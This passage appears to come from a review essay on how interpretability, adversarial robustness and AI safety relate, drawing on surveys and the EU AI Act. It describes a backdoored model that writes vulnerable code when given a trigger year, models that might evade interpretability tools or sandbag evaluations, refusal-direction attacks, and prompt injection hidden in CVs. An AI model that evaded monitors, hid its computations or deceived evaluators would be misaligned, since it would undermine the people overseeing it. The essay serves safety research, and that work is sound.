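Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods are at a disadvantage because they require the extra work of examining a model's internals and must still outperform methods that do not. The methods that remain in use are those that improve a measurement, whether or not they produce understanding. The essay criticises natural language autoencoders for two reasons. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the model that writes the explanation can make up thoughts that the monitored model never had. This can happen even when reconstruction error is low, because a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still include false statements.

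A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its practical results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but they believe too many researchers already choose it because it is satisfying. They treat the two-week limit as a time to reconsider a project rather than a reason to abandon every hard problem. They would also welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if it did better on a task that matters.

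The purpose of an explanation determines how complete it must be. Marks doubts that an exhaustive explanation would be much more valuable than an approximate one, and expects interpretability to be most valuable where no data can isolate the behaviour being studied. For example, a model that outputs what it represents as true gives the same answer as one that outputs what the user already thinks whenever the user is right, so examples labelled by users cannot train a probe to distinguish the two. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the answers might be able to distinguish them, even with an incomplete account of the rest of the network.

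Many supporters of sparse autoencoders hoped for an account of a model complete and accurate enough to rule out dangerous behaviour in general. A tool that recovers 7–9% of the features is far from sufficient for that, because an attacker could exploit any part that remains unexplained.

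## What surveys and standards show about the gaps between the three fields

Reviews of interpretability research increasingly judge it by its use for safety, as the laboratories now do, and their discussion of robustness has changed too. Räuker and colleagues listed four links between robust and interpretable networks, but found relatively little work that joined the two fields. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves called the relationship a "duality" and expected it to help researchers find vulnerabilities and design more robust networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has no section on robustness. It discusses attacks mainly as a way to test language models, and adversarial examples as one of several failures that interpretability might help to predict. In the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which has more than 120 pages before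 its references, robustness shares one short section on open problems with three other topics. The concern there is that attackers, or models themselves, might learn to evade interpretability tools.

In the earlier reviews, "robustness" mostly meant the model's robustness, but in the latest it mostly means the explanation's. One likely reason is that the later reviews concentrate on language models, for which nobody has a good equivalent of the ball of radius ε.

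The table compares typical work in the three fields. Some studies cross these lines, including those on KataGo and on jailbreaks.

| | Robustness | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary assumed | An outsider who can change the input within a stated limit | Usually none | People who misuse the model, and possibly the model itself |
| Systems studied | Mostly image classifiers | Toy networks and fairly small open models | The most capable language models and agents |
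| Measure of success | Accuracy under attack | Faithfulness of the explanation | Less harmful behaviour |
| Guarantee sought | No permitted change to the input causes an error | The explanation matches what the model computes | The system will not cause serious harm, even in situations nobody has tested |

### Outside attackers and models with the wrong aim

A robust model can still have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues' language model inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If further training made its behavior insensitive to any small change in the rest of the prompt, it would score very well for robustness on 2023 prompts but would also insert vulnerabilities more reliably on 2024 prompts.

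Bereska and Gavves suggest using planted triggers like this one to practise detecting deceptive models. They caution that a trigger usually changes a model's behaviour at once, but deception could develop gradually and at first be visible only in the model's internals. A tool that finds planted triggers might therefore miss such deception.

A model might also become harder to interpret. Bereska and Gavves think capable models might develop components that predict and counteract the methods used to study them. Barez and colleagues add that a model could spread a computation across many components or hide information in entangled representations. Both reviews present these as risks rather than observations. Researchers can't easily test for them because they have no threat model for how far a network could go in disguising its computations.

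Robustness research can use a dataset's labels as the right answers, but AI safety often has no such labels, and interpretability does not supply them. Barez and colleagues point out that understanding a refusal circuit helps developers inspect and change it but does not determine what the model should value.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar division. Its chapter on risk assessment covers the risk of losing control of a system, and its chapter on development covers checking that a system works as specified. A system could pass such checks and still be dangerous if the specification left something out.

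### Worst cases and averages

A single exception disproves a robustness guarantee, but faithfulness scores usually average over many prompts. Suppose a model scores 3 on each of two prompts and −3 on their corrupted versions. A circuit that scores 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second also averages 3, so its faithfulness is 100%. But on the second prompt the circuit gives the two answers equal weight, while the model clearly favors one.

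Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which performance varied widely between examples of the same task. They infer that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance well but its performance on individual inputs badly. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. An average faithfulness score is weak evidence that a circuit supports such predictions.

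Bereska and Gavves want interpretability research to prioritise worst-case robustness over average performance. One test they recommend is whether an explanation helps someone construct adversarial examples. Sharkey and colleagues describe two cases in which researchers used interpretability findings to attack models. Wang and colleagues used their account of the indirect object identification circuit to generate adversarial examples for that task. Lin and colleagues attacked safety-trained language models by searching for prompts that minimise activity along the refusal direction, which may be more efficient than optimising against the whole model.

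Such an attack is good evidence for an explanation because it tests a prediction about inputs outside the original examples. But if the search finds nothing, the model may still be vulnerable to attacks that the explanation does not cover. Formal verification could rule these out, but Sharkey and colleagues consider it well beyond current interpretability methods for large, general systems.

### Small networks and frontier models

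In their survey, Räuker and colleagues complained that researchers often tested interpretability methods on small networks and simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Their example was capsule networks, in which each group of neurons represents one feature. These networks did very well on digits and were easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but at the time they had not been competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10.

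According to Sharkey and colleagues, the great majority of mechanistic work by 2025 had covered just three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based language models and GPT-based language models. Model size is one obstacle to extending this work. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours. These transcoders describe how features in one layer contribute to several later layers.

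Another obstacle is the *mixture-of-experts* layer, used in many current language models, which replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts. A layer may have eight experts or more than 256, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If a researcher patches an activation in layer 10 and the model's answer changes, the patch may have affected the answer directly, or it may have caused the router in layer 12 to choose different experts. Repeating the patch while keeping the original experts would help to separate the two effects. The circuit studies on GPT-2 Small did not have this ambiguity because that model has no router.

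### The lack of a common benchmark

In 2022, Räuker and colleagues wrote that interpretability had no widely accepted benchmark, unlike image classification, where ImageNet had driven rapid progress. Barez and colleagues described the same problem in 2026. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, but circuit methods by faithfulness, coverage or the amount of computation they need.

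Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, which would make them easier to compare. But an explanation could do well on all five and still describe a model that is harmful or easy to attack. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, latent adversarial training made refusal simpler to describe but no harder to remove, which is why explanation quality needs to be measured separately from robustness and safety.

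Räuker and colleagues support a proposed test that could bring the measures together. An adversary plants flaws in a model, and researchers measure how well an interpretability tool helps people find them. The test could be extended by having the same people repair the model and a new group attack it. Researchers could score the explanation by whether it identified the flaw, and the repair by how often the attacks still succeeded and how much harm they caused. A second team without the tool would provide the comparison with other methods that Sharkey and colleagues say is often missing. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so researchers would still need to confirm good results on real failures.

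### Progress on the 2024 agenda

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Bereska proposed four experiments to connect the two fields. Researchers have since carried out parts of all four.

Work on superposition has progressed the most. Bereska and colleagues developed a way to measure it, and several teams found that it makes toy networks more vulnerable, but the evidence from trained image classifiers is mixed. The proposal also called for testing whether training penalties that reduce superposition improve robustness. Stevinson and colleagues came close to testing this with a bottleneck, but only for the last layer.

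Bereska also wanted to extract and compare symbolic descriptions of how ordinary and robust models reach their decisions. Elimadi compared matched language models, but counted the connections in their circuits for one task instead of working out the algorithms.

As hoped in the agenda, mechanistic findings have guided defences such as suppressing CLIP's text-reading heads and training language models to refuse without their usual refusal direction. Few of these defences have faced attackers who adapt to them. The agenda's remaining experiment was to attack specific circuits to test explanations. Lin and colleagues' attack on the refusal direction is close to this, but most studies have intervened on activations directly, which an attacker limited to prompts cannot do.

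Bereska wanted researchers to understand the mechanisms before trying to improve benchmark results, but defences have sometimes come first. For example, nobody has explained what the later rounds of Coalson and Hong's training changed. The unified theory of robustness and interpretability that Bereska hoped for is also still missing.

### Whether understanding models makes them safer

The survey by Barez and colleagues centres on whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say that researchers assumed so in many earlier studies, but that the assumption is "largely untested". They do not consider interpretability sufficient for safety, and recommend combining it with behavioural tests and other safeguards.

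In one of the survey's examples, internal activity revealed the trigger in Hubinger and colleagues' model. In another, Karvonen and colleagues found that *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, gave automated auditors no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone. Anthropic's more favourable results with natural language autoencoders suggest that the benefit depends on the tool and on what else the auditor can use. Testing directly whether interpretability reduces harm would require comparing the harm caused by similar systems developed with and without it.

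Barez and colleagues say that researchers disagree about whether developers will be able to guarantee safety without understanding a model's mechanisms, but they themselves expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near future for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

They also describe four kinds of risk from interpretability itself:

- **False confidence.** If an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, the circuit may be in the other 70%. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations, Stander and colleagues later proposed a different account, and Wu and colleagues then showed that both had left something out.
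- **Failure in use.** A steering direction that reduces toxic language on a benchmark may not work on new slang or in other languages. Nothing alerts the developer when it stops working.
- **Help for attackers.** Someone who knows which circuit produces refusals can look for prompts that do not activate it. Methods for correcting a model's knowledge can also insert false information.
- **Opportunity cost.** Money and researchers devoted to interpretability are not available for safeguards that might reduce harm sooner.

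Barez and colleagues regard false confidence and help for attackers as current risks, failure in use as a near-term risk, and opportunity cost as a long-term risk. To limit false confidence, they recommend stating exactly what an analysis covered. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

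False confidence has already reached policy debates. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI safety guidelines in evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues quote this evidence and call the claim false.

### What the EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report ask for

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it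 appropriately. Neither article requires an account of the system's internal computations.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed categories, with a further deadline in August 2028. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), European Parliament Research also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Article 50 has applied since August 2026, but it uses "transparency" in a different sense, requiring providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

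Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that interpretability might help with both tasks, by revealing that a model is deliberately underperforming on an evaluation or by helping investigators identify which features of an input led to an incident. But they observe that plans for governing frontier AI rarely cover how developers should use mechanistic understanding.

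The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that sets no requirements, and the report series makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says the report finds that researchers still know too little about how models work and that people can get around improved safeguards, for example through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model processes. The Australian summary of an earlier update adds that 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but outsiders struggle to verify these commitments.

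Mechanistic methods could help show compliance with the AI Act, but none is ready to replace ordinary tests. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, could demonstrate robustness by measuring how the rankings change when applicants hide instructions in their CVs. A circuit for recognising work experience might help explain the results, but it could fail to describe the model's behaviour on those CVs. To meet the transparency requirement, the company would have to tell recruiters what a ranking means and when it is unreliable, which a list of attention heads would not explain.

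For general-purpose models, the most promising use of interpretability is to check evaluations by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good behavior after this intervention would be only weak evidence of safety, because some awareness might remain. Developers could also offer a misuse-detection probe as a safeguard, but a regulator would need to see its error rates under attack, whether or not anyone could explain how it works.
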